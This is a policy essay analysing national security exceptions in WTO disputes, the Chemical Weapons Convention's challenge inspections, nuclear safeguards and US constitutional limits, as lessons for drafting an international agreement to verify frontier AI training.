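In *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* (June 2020) the panel accepted that a serious emergency existed and applied the test from the Russian case to each measure separately. It found that keeping Saudi lawyers away from a Qatari company was a plausible part of ending all dealings with Qatar. Refusing to prosecute the pirates was not, because it did nothing to end dealings with Qatar and harmed rights holders from other countries, such as football leagues. This is the only one of the seven rulings in which a state passed the emergency test but failed the plausibility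 test. Saudi Arabia appealed, and the two governments dropped the case in 2022 after reconciling.

The cases against the United States depended on whether an emergency existed. In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, including on imports from allies, under a 1962 statute on imports that threaten national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each pursued a complaint until a panel ruled. On 9 December 2022 the panels found that the worldwide overcapacity in steel that the United States relied on was not an emergency in international relations.

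Twelve days later another panel ruled on a requirement that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". The United States had introduced it in 2020, after Beijing tightened its control of the territory. The WTO's *United States – Origin Marking Requirement* (2022) repeats the finding that panels may review the subparagraphs, and concludes that the United States had not shown an emergency. The panel accepted that relations were strained but found that trade and cooperation had largely continued.

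In this case, the Office of the United States Trade Representative argued in its *U.S. Oral Closing Statement* that even if a panel reviewed a security measure, it had no power to recommend that the state withdraw it. After the ruling, a spokesman said that the label would stay and that the United States would not "cede our judgment or decision-making over essential security matters to the WTO", as quoted in Semafor's *The US can't say Hong Kong products are 'made in China'*. The United States also kept the tariffs, and in June 2025 it doubled the rate on steel to 50 percent.

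### Appeals to an empty court

The United States could appeal these rulings rather than defy them. WTO members may appeal a panel report to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal with seven seats. Three judges hear each case, and WTO members appoint the judges by consensus. Since 2017 the United States has refused to agree to any appointment, and since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear a new appeal.

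Under WTO rules, members can't adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. Until they adopt it, the loser has no duty to comply and the winner can't get the WTO's permission to retaliate. The WTO's appeals tribunal has no judges, so a government that loses can block a ruling indefinitely by appealing. The United States did this with all five rulings in January 2023.

On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 of the 166 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats on the Appellate Body. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States replied that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and referred to 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Some members have set up an interim arrangement to arbitrate appeals among themselves, but the United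 States has not joined. Since 2021 EU law has allowed the EU to retaliate against a government that loses before a panel and blocks the case by appealing.

The veto on appointments works as a broader reservation than Article XXI, though no treaty text describes it as one. It covers every subject, requires no stated reason and has no time limit. It also lets every other member avoid unwelcome rulings, so the Saudi government could use a gap that Washington had created. An AI agreement that required unanimous agreement on each new panellist would contain the same hidden opt-out, however tightly its security clause was drafted.

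### What national law adds

Even a ruling that members have adopted has little direct force in the courts of the largest trading powers. The Uruguay Round Agreements Act of 1994, by which the United States joined the WTO, gives no effect to any WTO rule that is inconsistent with American law. Private parties can't sue on the basis of the WTO agreements, and an adverse ruling doesn't change a statute unless Congress acts. The act also lets Congress consider every five years whether to withdraw its approval of membership. The House of Representatives rejected withdrawal by 363 votes to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005.

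Bob Dole, the Senate Republican leader, wanted a further safeguard in return for supporting the act. In November 1994 President Clinton agreed to back a commission of five federal appeals judges, which would review final WTO rulings against the United States to determine whether a panel had exceeded its authority, added to American obligations, acted arbitrarily or ignored the proper standard of review. If the commission found such faults in three rulings within five years, any member of Congress could force a vote on leaving the WTO. Dole introduced a bill in 1995, but Congress never passed it.

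Like the German banana decision, the proposal responds to a pattern of failures rather than to one unwelcome result. Judges rather than ministers would have certified the faults, and WTO panels would have known which faults counted. As a model, it was weak because the commission would have examined only American defeats, and because the sanction was departure, which punishes everyone for what three panels did. Still, the government would have had to persuade five judges before it could use a WTO ruling as a reason to leave, whereas it can veto appointments without persuading anyone.

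The EU reached a similar position through its courts. In *Portugal v Council* (1999), the ECJ held that it would not normally judge the legality of EU measures by WTO rules. American and Japanese courts don't enforce those rules against their own governments, so if EU courts did, the EU would lose bargaining room that its trading partners kept. Léon Van Parys, a Belgian banana importer, later pointed out that the WTO had already condemned the EU's banana rules, but lost in 2005. In September 2008, six days after it protected Kadi against a decision that came from the UN Security Council, the ECJ refused compensation to FIAMM. The Italian battery maker had paid punitive American duties because the EU had not complied with the banana ruling.

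These national reservations have not stopped governments from complying when they chose to. In December 2003, President George W. Bush lifted emergency steel tariffs that the Appellate Body had ruled against the month before, while the EU was preparing to retaliate. Congress had given American law precedence over WTO rules in 1994, but that did not affect his decision. In arms control, Congress went further and gave the president the power to refuse some international inspections.

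### Deference written into the treaty

Article 17.6 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement also requires panels to defer to national authorities, but leaves the final decision with the panel. It applies when a national authority has decided that foreign firms are dumping goods. If the authority established the facts properly and evaluated them without bias, the panel must accept its evaluation, even if the panel would have reached a different one. If the agreement allows more than one interpretation, the panel must accept any permissible one that the authority used. American negotiators fought for this deference and modelled it on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which American judges then deferred to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

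It didn't protect them in the disputes they cared about most, which were over a method called zeroing. Suppose a foreign firm charges 100 for a product at home and sells two units in the United States, one for 90 and one for 110. Its average export price is also 100, so it isn't dumping on average. An authority that uses zeroing counts the first sale as dumped by 10 and the second as 0 instead of −10. It then finds dumping of 10 on sales of 200, which justifies a duty of 5 percent.

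The United States regarded zeroing as based on a permissible reading of the agreement. The Appellate Body held in a series of cases that the ordinary rules of interpretation excluded that reading, so there was no second permissible reading to defer to. American officials have since cited these rulings as proof that the tribunal ignored its instructions.

An instruction to defer to a state's interpretation of a treaty works only if the panel accepts that the text has more than one reasonable meaning, and lawyers trained to find the correct meaning will seldom accept this. Instructions about facts are easier to follow. An AI agreement could tell a panel to accept a national court's finding that a search would expose military secrets, provided the court examined the evidence fairly. That would constrain the panel more reliably than telling it to respect any reasonable reading of "national security".

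### The American proposal and the Yaoundé conference

The American position has been much the same under presidents of both parties. Third World Network, a development campaign group, reported that Katherine Tai, President Biden's trade representative, criticised the steel panels days before the Hong Kong ruling. In a December 2025 reform paper, USTR (2025) argued that only the state concerned can judge what its essential security interests are and what protecting them requires, because both judgments are "subjective assessments".

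USTR's *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), issued in March shortly before the WTO's ministerial conference, proposes that members adopt an authoritative interpretation of the security exception. Under WTO law, this takes a three-quarters majority. Each state would decide for itself what is necessary and whether an emergency exists. A panel would not review the claim and would only "note the invocation".

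The Biden administration had paired a similar proposal with a remedy. In December 2024 it suggested that a member harmed by a security measure could bring a non-violation complaint, which alleges that a lawful measure has deprived the complainant of a benefit it was entitled to expect. A government that loses such a case may keep its measure but should offer an adjustment, which can include compensation. The harmed member could therefore bring its case without a ruling on the reason for the measure. In 1947 an American delegate had similarly told Australia that a member hurt by a security measure could still seek redress.

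The remedy is flawed because complainants normally have to show that they could not have foreseen the measure, and everyone knows that the exception exists. The March 2026 paper's passage on security doesn't mention compensation. IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the Trump administration still supports the idea.

The conference, held in Yaoundé, Cameroon, at the end of March, did not settle the question. Ministers agreed on neither a declaration nor a work plan for reform, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). The immediate cause was a dispute over a ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions. Brazil blocked the text to protest the lack of progress on agriculture, Africanews' *WTO talks in Yaounde end in deadlock over e-commerce customs duties* (2026) reported. The United States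 then refused to endorse the joint statement on reform, according to the Centre for European Reform, a think tank.

Talks on WTO reform continue in Geneva. In September, Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) noted that nobody had reported any progress on dispute settlement since December 2024. In October, however, members discussed how to make panel reports final, so that an appeal could no longer leave a dispute unresolved. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

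### The case for letting states judge for themselves

Defenders of a self-judging clause have a strong practical argument. USTR calls litigation over essential security "futile" because no government will withdraw a measure it thinks its security requires. The record since 2018 largely supports this. When the Russian ruling came out, IELP Blog's *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019) predicted that the United States would probably not comply with a ruling against its steel tariffs, and the United States did not comply. When governments ignore a tribunal's orders, its weakness becomes obvious, and other governments may learn that they can defy it with little consequence.

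The defenders add that a trade panel is a poor judge of danger. It has no intelligence service, and a state facing a genuine threat may be unable to prove it without revealing its sources. A ruling in favor of the state invoking the exception can also appear to endorse its conduct. The panel report in the Russian case gave legal backing to measures against Ukraine, which Russia had partly occupied, whereas a panel that only noted the invocation would not have endorsed them.

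The claim that such rulings damaged the WTO is harder to establish. The United States began blocking appointments two years before the first ruling on Article XXI, mainly over antidumping and the Appellate Body's alleged overreach, so the security rulings can't have caused the body's paralysis. But two administrations that disagreed about much else both opposed the rulings, and the United States now has another demand that members must meet or refuse before it will consider a settlement. Without the rulings, the WTO would probably still have no working Appellate Body, but there might be one fewer obstacle to restoring it.

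If the steel panels had only noted the American claim without judging it, any government with a struggling industry could have called overcapacity an emergency, and no one could have ruled against it. The rulings at least informed other governments that the American claim was unfounded. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, providing that information is most of what an international body has to do, since the members themselves impose the consequences. But the EU, China, Canada and others had retaliated against the steel tariffs in 2018, more than four years before the panels reported.

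### Copying Article XXI into an AI agreement

The panels' division of labour could suit inspections, though the seven cases suggest that objective conditions would limit governments more than the plausibility test would. All five rulings against the United States rested on the objective condition that an emergency exist, while the plausibility test defeated a government only once. Almost any refusal to let foreigners into a military data centre plausibly protects a secret, so that test would rarely stop Norland's ministry. A condition that a panel can check might stop it, for example that armed forces personnel run the site, or that the ministry had declared it a military site before the inspectors asked.

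The panel would also have to work quickly. Ukraine waited two and a half years for its ruling and China more than four and a half for the steel ruling, while a training run may last a few months. A standing panel whose decisions cannot be appealed could rule within days. If the parties won't let it overrule a great power, it could still state publicly whether the conditions were met and leave the other parties to respond.

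Paragraph (a), the right to withhold information, would cause the most trouble in an AI agreement. In a trade agreement this right is a side issue, because the main obligations concern tariffs and market access. An AI inspectorate, however, would ask for little except information: how many chips a site holds, what they were doing last month, and who ordered the work. Unlike paragraph (b), paragraph (a) lists no circumstances that a panel could check. Russia relied on it to avoid explaining itself, and the panel found that Russia had said enough but did not decide how far the right extends. If negotiators copied the paragraph word for word, Norland could refuse each of the inspectorate's requests by stating that it considered the answer sensitive. Negotiators would have to name the kinds of information a state may withhold, such as a model's parameters or the content of military work, and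 make everything else subject to inspection.

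## What national security exemptions did to chemical and nuclear inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned chemical weapons since it took effect on 29 April 1997, and it has 193 parties. Its negotiators had to solve the problem that Article XXI leaves open, because inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague look for information in factories and military bases that also hold unrelated secrets. The negotiators gave host countries several ways to protect those secrets but no right to turn inspectors away, although the United States gave its president that right by statute in 1998.

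### A duty to let inspectors in

Article XXII of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to the Convention's articles (*Article XXII Reservations*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). States may make reservations to the annexes, which contain the detailed inspection rules, only if the reservations are compatible with the Convention's object and purpose. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the annexes bind the parties as fully as the articles do.

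Most inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are routine visits to sites that states have declared. A challenge inspection can go anywhere, at another party's request. When the United States proposed challenge inspections in 1984, governments checked arms treaties only from a distance, with satellites and spies. Amy Smithson writes in *Still Rudderless*, a 1999 essay on the Convention's first two years, that the proposal shocked them.

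Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, says that a party "shall permit" a challenge inspection. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop one, and can do so only if three quarters of all its members, or 31, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. Neither the requesting state nor the state under suspicion takes part in the decision.

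The Verification Annex then sets a timetable.

| Hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country | Latest time for each step |
|---|---|
| 12 before | The host learns which site they want to see |
| 12 after | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 after | The host accepts the boundary they asked for or proposes a wider one |
| 36 after | The host has brought them to the boundary |
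| 108 after | The host lets them in |

The inspection may last up to 84 hours. A host that uses every deadline can have five days between learning the location and admitting inspectors, who may not search departing staff or their private cars. The delay and the ban on searches matter less for chemicals than they would for AI, because chemicals leave traces in soil and drains that inspectors can sample from outside the boundary, while an engineer could carry a copy of a model past the gate on a portable drive.

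### Managed access

The most useful text for other treaties is in Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, which covers challenge inspections under Article IX. Paragraph 41 requires the host to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional obligations it has regarding property rights or searches and seizures. The host may also take the measures needed to protect national security, but it may not use either ground to conceal a violation. Under paragraph 42, a host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern that prompted the inspection in some other way.

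Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can limit what inspectors see through managed access. It can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It can also ask inspectors to choose a few rooms at random or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to part of the site.

Suppose inspectors suspect a Norland military laboratory of making nerve agent in a room that actually contains a secret radar. Norland covers the radar, lets one inspector look in from the doorway, and allows a swab of the floor, which the team tests only for listed chemicals. The inspector learns that the room contains no chemical plant and no trace of nerve agent, but nothing about the radar. If Norland's constitution required a judge's warrant for the room, Norland could wait for one without breaking the Convention, provided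 it did its best to address the inspectors' suspicion in the meantime.

The clause is mostly tight for an escape clause. It specifies the grounds for limiting access and requires a substitute for the access withheld. The inspectors' final report must assess how much access the host gave, and the Executive Council reviews that report. The weak point is the phrase "every reasonable effort", because a host can always say that it tried.

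Trial inspections suggest that hosts seldom need to refuse entry altogether. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on a workshop where John Walker of the British Foreign Office described Britain's trials at its own government sites, which were mainly meant to find ways of protecting secrets. His first lesson was that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided", though he said that access should have limits and that the host must prepare the site carefully.

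Participants in the same workshop were less confident that managed access would satisfy inspectors, who grow suspicious when a host asks for a lot of it. Random selection works for identical bunkers but poorly for a laboratory whose rooms have different uses. In the workshop's fictional case, inspectors saw five of a building's 15 rooms. If one room had hidden a weapons project, a random choice would have missed it two times out of three. Some participants thought the inspectors should have walked through the whole building with the doors open before choosing.

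The experts also doubted that inspectors would ever find chemical shells. A guilty government would keep inspectors out of the building where the shells were stored, because refusing entry would do it less political damage than discovery. The legal duty to admit inspectors makes such a refusal a breach that the other parties can see and respond to, but it can't prevent the refusal.

### The American act of 1998

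The US Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect, and attached 28 conditions. The first was a notice to the other parties that the Senate kept its constitutional right to attach reservations despite the limits in Article XXII. The Senate attached no formal reservations and instead set its limits through conditions that bind the US government domestically. Condition 18 forbids the government to let samples leave the country for analysis. Condition 28 requires a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if the site's owner objects.

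Congress turned these conditions into law in October 1998 and added others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998) contains four provisions that limit inspections.

| Section | What it provides | How it fits the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| 304(f) | No sample may go to a laboratory outside the United States | Conflicts with the inspectors' right to have samples analysed elsewhere |
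| 305 | If an owner refuses consent, the government needs a warrant | Paragraph 41 largely allows for it |
| 307 | The president may refuse an inspection that "may pose a threat" to national security | Conflicts with the duty to permit inspections |
| 402 | Sites need not report mixtures with less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical, or open to routine inspection because of them | Departs from the 30 percent that governments had informally agreed |

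For a routine inspection, a judge must promptly issue a warrant once the government shows, among other things, that the site must report its chemicals and that the OPCW chose it by the proper procedure. For a challenge inspection, the government must show probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. This is much harder because the evidence usually belongs to a foreign government that may not want an American judge to see it. Tucker's workshop noted that a site with three unwilling owners would need three warrants, and that most other countries require none.

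The sample ban matters most for new poisons that aren't on the Convention's lists. The OPCW's portable equipment uses software that hides most results to protect trade secrets and doesn't report unlisted chemicals, so inspectors have to send a sample to an outside laboratory to identify one. American officials offered to buy the OPCW a mobile laboratory so that it could do the analysis in the United States. Smithson thought this would fail because members were unlikely to approve the equipment or to trust an American laboratory's analysis of an American sample.

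The 80 percent threshold applies only to Schedule 3, which lists chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene. The act sets a 10 percent threshold for the more dangerous chemicals in Schedule 2. A higher threshold lets more factories avoid declaring what they make, and inspectors don't routinely visit factories that haven't declared anything.

Section 307 is the broadest of the four. Its only limit is its opening phrase, "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons". The president alone judges whether an inspection poses a threat, and a possible threat is enough to refuse it. A refusal has no expiry date, and the act doesn't require the government to offer the inspectors anything in exchange. Because the other parties to the Convention never agreed to section 307, a refusal under it would still breach the Convention. The section remains in force in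 Title 22 of the U.S. Code.

Other parts of the act protect secrets without turning inspectors away. An owner who loses trade secrets to an inspection can sue the American government. Once the owner has made a basic case, the government has to disprove it. If the government has to pay because of something an inspector did, it must impose sanctions on that person for at least ten years. An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team.

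### What other countries copied

Before the act passed, Smithson warned in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that other governments would exploit any American loopholes. By mid-1999 she had some evidence of this, partly from interviews with people who asked her not to name them.

Much of it concerned how American officials treated inspectors rather than the act. Inspectors wanted to tag shells in American storage bunkers so that they could choose some at random for testing and track the rest until the army destroyed them. The Americans suggested tagging two per bunker, and the sides settled on three. The Americans held to three even where a bunker contained shells with two different agents, which she thought called for at least six. They also refused to let inspectors weigh one-ton containers of agent, citing safety, but admitted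 in private that weighing would have shown that the quantities in the American declaration were wrong. The OPCW consistently gave the United States the lowest of its three grades for cooperation.

| American practice | Who followed it | What Smithson reports |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on tagging and testing shells | Russia and South Korea | They repeated the American reasons almost word for word |
| No weighing of containers | India | It resisted the use of weighing equipment |
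| No samples abroad | Two countries she doesn't name | They told the OPCW's head that they would adopt the same ban |
| Higher threshold for mixtures | None named | She expected others to consider it |
| President's right to refuse | None named | She expected others to use it as a precedent |

The first two rows describe copying that had already happened, and the third describes a promise to copy. The last two are predictions, including the one about Section 307, the exemption that most worried the critics. The threshold prediction was too pessimistic, because in May 2000 the parties formally agreed on 30 percent for Schedule 3, and the American figure remained an exception.

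The evidence that governments copied the American position is fairly good but not conclusive. Two governments repeated American reasons almost word for word, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. India sat on the Executive Council, where its officials could read an American inspection agreement that allowed inspectors to weigh boxes of munitions but not containers. Smithson admits that India might have learned of the American position in some other way. Both governments had their own reasons to limit inspections, so they may have taken only their arguments from the United States. Russia otherwise received inspectors well and even helped them repair equipment.

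Other countries also weakened inspections independently of the American example. Germany, France and Japan pushed for a rule that inspectors must let the host photocopy their notebooks. The OPCW's legal adviser said this would violate the inspectors' protection under the Convention, but the Executive Council went ahead, and soon almost every country was asking for copies. Inspectors are less likely to write down suspicions if the host will read their notes, especially since any country can bar an individual inspector without giving a reason.

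By June 1999 the United States had still not declared its chemical industry, as the Convention required, because Congress had been slow to pass the act. Some members of the Executive Council, including Italy, China, France and Germany, also responded by threatening to stop inspections in their own countries until it made the declaration. In models of treaty design, such retaliation can hold an agreement together. But copying another state's excuse weakens the agreement, because the state that copies it has no interest in seeing the first state give it up.

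### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The main test of the exemption in section 307 would be a challenge inspection, but the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) states that no party requested one between 1997 and July 2025, so no president had one to refuse. Section 307 also covers routine inspections, and there is no publicly known case of a president using it to refuse one. The act would not necessarily make such a refusal public. It requires the president to report every year on inspections in the United States and on disruptions to inspections abroad, but the reporting requirement doesn't mention refusals.

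The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Cuba accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and OPCW investigations later found that it had used chemical weapons several times since 2014, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. Ahmet Uzumcu (2024), who led the OPCW at the time, said that members should normally have requested a challenge inspection in Syria but that none was willing to. After an attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues that they should have asked for an inspection.

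In 2002 Tucker gave three reasons why no government had requested an inspection. Governments weigh the political damage an accusation could cause, don't want to reveal how they got their intelligence, and fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. His workshop added that the long wait had raised expectations, so people would see a first inspection that found no proof as a failure.

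Other kinds of mission have also taken the place of challenge inspections. The OPCW has sent teams to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom after the use or threatened use of poisons. Most went at the invitation of the country where the poisoning took place. These teams could identify the substance but couldn't search a laboratory in the country that had made it. The OPCW's staff can't fill this gap because the Convention doesn't allow them to start an investigation on their own, as the Director-General told the Executive Council in October 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

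Section 307 explains little of this. If fear of retaliation held Washington back, the section should have made it more willing to request an inspection of Iran, because the president could refuse any inspection that Iran demanded in return. Yet Washington never made such a request, and no other party requested an inspection of Syria or anyone else. The exemption may have had a smaller effect by making an American request look hypocritical and giving the accused state a ready answer. No government has said that this influenced its decision, but governments seldom explain why they didn't do something.

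Routine verification worked well despite the American exemptions. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared weapons, which completed the destruction, under OPCW supervision, of the more than 70,000 tonnes that the parties had declared. The failure to use challenge inspections did harm where weapons were undeclared, above all in Syria, because these inspections are the Convention's tool for finding such weapons. An AI inspectorate that relied on challenge inspections would be in a worse position, because a secret training run is by definition undeclared. It would need the power to begin inspections itself, so that no government had to make the accusation.

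### Whether the Senate needed the exemptions

Defenders of the exemptions argue that the Senate might not have accepted the Convention without them, and that a Convention with American loopholes was better than one without the United States. Smithson accepts the second point because she thought American absence would have seriously undermined the Convention.

The first part is plausible for the Senate's own conditions. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, which in this case meant 67. In September 1996 the White House had withdrawn the Convention from the Senate after Bob Dole, then the Republican candidate for president, warned senators against illusory arms deals. The Convention's supporters and opponents negotiated the conditions, and Dole endorsed it just before the vote. It passed with 74 votes, only seven more than it needed. Without condition 18, the Convention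 would have failed if eight of the senators who voted in favour had insisted on that condition, but nobody knows whether eight would have.

The argument is much weaker for section 307, which was not a condition of the Senate's consent. Congress wrote it into the act after the United States had already joined the Convention. The government needed the act to collect declarations from industry, so opponents could still have blocked it to win concessions. But the agencies with the most secrets to protect had not asked for the exemption. According to Smithson, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the Convention's inspection rules, and the industry did not ask Congress for any of the measures that reduced inspections.

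The Clinton administration played down the exemption. Some officials called it standard wording that would deal with frivolous requests, and others said that no president would ever use it. Smithson replied that the Convention already had a procedure for frivolous requests. Pete Domenici, a Republican senator, objected that a provision nobody meant to use would only encourage other countries to do the same. Joseph Biden, who had led the Democratic campaign for ratification, said that the sample ban "opens a huge loophole".

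If the officials were right that no president would use section 307, its supporters had little to lose whether they kept it or dropped it. Its value was in reassuring members of Congress who distrusted foreign inspectors. Such reassurance can persuade a legislature, but managed access also provided it, and the other parties had agreed to managed access.

### Exclusions in nuclear inspections

Nuclear treaties include exemptions that the other side accepted in advance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material to make them. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed a secret programme in Iraq, the agency drafted a model Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives its inspectors more information and access to places the state has not declared as nuclear sites. A state that can't provide access to some of these places must make every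 reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means, much as in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The United States signed its Additional Protocol with the IAEA in 1998, and it took effect in January 2009. It follows the IAEA's model protocol but excludes any case that would give the agency access to activities of "direct national security significance" or to places and information associated with them. The United States decides which activities qualify and whether to allow managed access to them. Officials can apply the exclusion by leaving a site out of the American declaration, in which case the agency may never know to ask about it.

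This exclusion is worded nearly as loosely as section 307, but it has done far less harm. More than 140 states now have an Additional Protocol in force, and countries such as Germany and Japan accepted the model without the exclusion. Much of the difference comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States, and doesn't require them to accept inspections. The United States volunteered for them, partly because countries with civilian nuclear industries complained in the 1960s that inspections would put them at a disadvantage. The IAEA isn't trying to establish whether the United States has nuclear weapons, so it loses little when its inspectors are denied access there.

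An AI agreement that capped training runs everywhere would have no such privileged class of states, and the United States would be one of the countries that inspectors most needed to check. If negotiators copied the American exclusion into it, China could reasonably demand the same exclusion, and the agreement would then not cover the largest government projects in both countries.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty limits how much area a host state can exclude from inspection. Inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of an underground explosion. The host may declare parts of this area restricted, but each restricted site can cover at most 4 square kilometres, and all of them together at most 50. If the inspectors show that they can't do their work from outside a restricted site, the host must admit some of them for specific tasks. A dispute over a site's size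 can be settled with a map, without revealing the secrets that would have to be examined in a dispute over its sensitivity.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Section 307 | US Additional Protocol | Test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the other side agree to it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides what to protect? | The host, in negotiation with the inspectors | The president | The United States | The host, within size limits |
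| What does the host owe instead? | Every reasonable effort to answer the concern | Nothing | Nothing for excluded activities | Access for specific tasks, if the inspectors show the need |

Nobody has tested the restricted zones in a real inspection, because the test ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several have not. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents mainly doubted that small tests could be detected under the treaty and that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing, so a broader exemption from inspections would not have addressed their concerns.

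The IAEA's dispute with North Korea in 1993 is the clearest example of a state claiming a security exemption it didn't have. The agency found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match the samples, and asked for a special inspection of two sites it suspected of storing nuclear waste. North Korea replied that they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme. The agency's board rejected the excuse and reported the country to the UN Security Council on 1 April, less than three weeks after North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

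The IAEA's inspectors never got the special inspection they asked for. But within weeks other governments knew that North Korea was hiding something, which led to the negotiations that froze its plutonium production in 1994. If North Korea's agreement with the IAEA had contained the national security exclusion in the US agreement, it could have lawfully refused the inspection, and the IAEA's board would have had no breach to report.

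## Constitutional limits an agreement on frontier AI would meet

A government can drop a security exclusion if its partners insist, but it can't give up rights that its constitution protects. An AI agreement needs a reservation clause only where one of its duties conflicts with a constitutional limit that the parties can't deal with in advance.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is a good test of constitutional limits because its obligations are so extensive. The United States, China and the other parties would register every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025). Inspectors would monitor registered sites continuously and could enter a suspected one within 24 hours. The parties would also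 ban conducting, publishing or teaching research that could greatly advance general-purpose AI, and would interview scientists who used to do such research.

### What a treaty can do in American law

In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of Clarice Covert, whom an American military court in England had convicted without a jury of killing her husband, an air force sergeant. An agreement with Britain let American military courts try servicemen's families there. Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation could give the government power "free from the restraints of the Constitution". Only three justices joined his opinion, but a majority of the court repeated the principle in 1988. If a treaty on frontier AI requires a search that the Constitution forbids, American judges will stop the search and the United States will breach the treaty.

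A treaty duty can lack force in American courts even if it violates nobody's constitutional rights. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, found that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexicans sentenced to death that they could contact their consulate. It required American courts to reconsider their cases, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused to reopen the case of José Medellín, one of the 51, and executed him in August 2008 after the Supreme Court upheld its refusal by six votes to three in *Medellín v. Texas*. The ICJ's ruling bound the United States under international law, but neither the treaties nor the president's order had made it law that state judges must apply.

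An AI inspectorate's order would probably have the same weakness. It would bind the United States, but a company could ignore it until Congress passed a statute. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise expect that American agencies would need new legislation before they could license AI models. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up only voluntary testing before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding's briefing *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

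Presidents can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by concluding executive agreements and non-binding arrangements, which they now do more often than they conclude treaties, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). But a president acting alone could hardly order private companies to admit foreign inspectors. A third route is approval by ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, which the United States used to join the WTO and to approve a 1972 agreement on strategic missiles. Since an AI agreement would need a statute anyway, the president could take this route without needing 67 senators, although 41 can usually block a bill.

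### Searches of data centres

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and a search ordinarily needs a warrant based on probable cause, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains. This rule also applies to foreign inspectors. *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton, 1992), a study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, treated their inspections as acts of the American government, which has to let them in.

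Stockton saw no constitutional obstacle to inspecting federal sites, because the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect the government from itself. The government could probably also make contractors and licence holders waive their rights, if the waiver was rationally related to its interest. That would cover a company training models for the armed forces. If Congress required a licence for large training runs, the waiver might cover every frontier developer, but courts may not accept one that broad. The Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, revived a Kansas kennel owner's lawsuit against warrantless inspections, including his claim that the state can't make a licence depend on giving up Fourth Amendment rights.

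Lawyers who defend warrantless treaty inspections rely mainly on an exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated industries, whose owners expect inspectors. The Supreme Court has recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and scrapping cars. In 2015 it refused to add hotels. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's summary of a Kansas case, even in these industries the government must show a substantial interest, a need to inspect without warrants, and rules that adequately replace a warrant.

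Stockton advised Congress to regulate chemical plants closely enough to qualify for the Fourth Amendment exception that allows warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries, and advised negotiators to state how often routine inspections would occur. AI is far from qualifying, since the bills that King & Spalding reviewed would create the first federal requirement to give the government access to frontier models before release.

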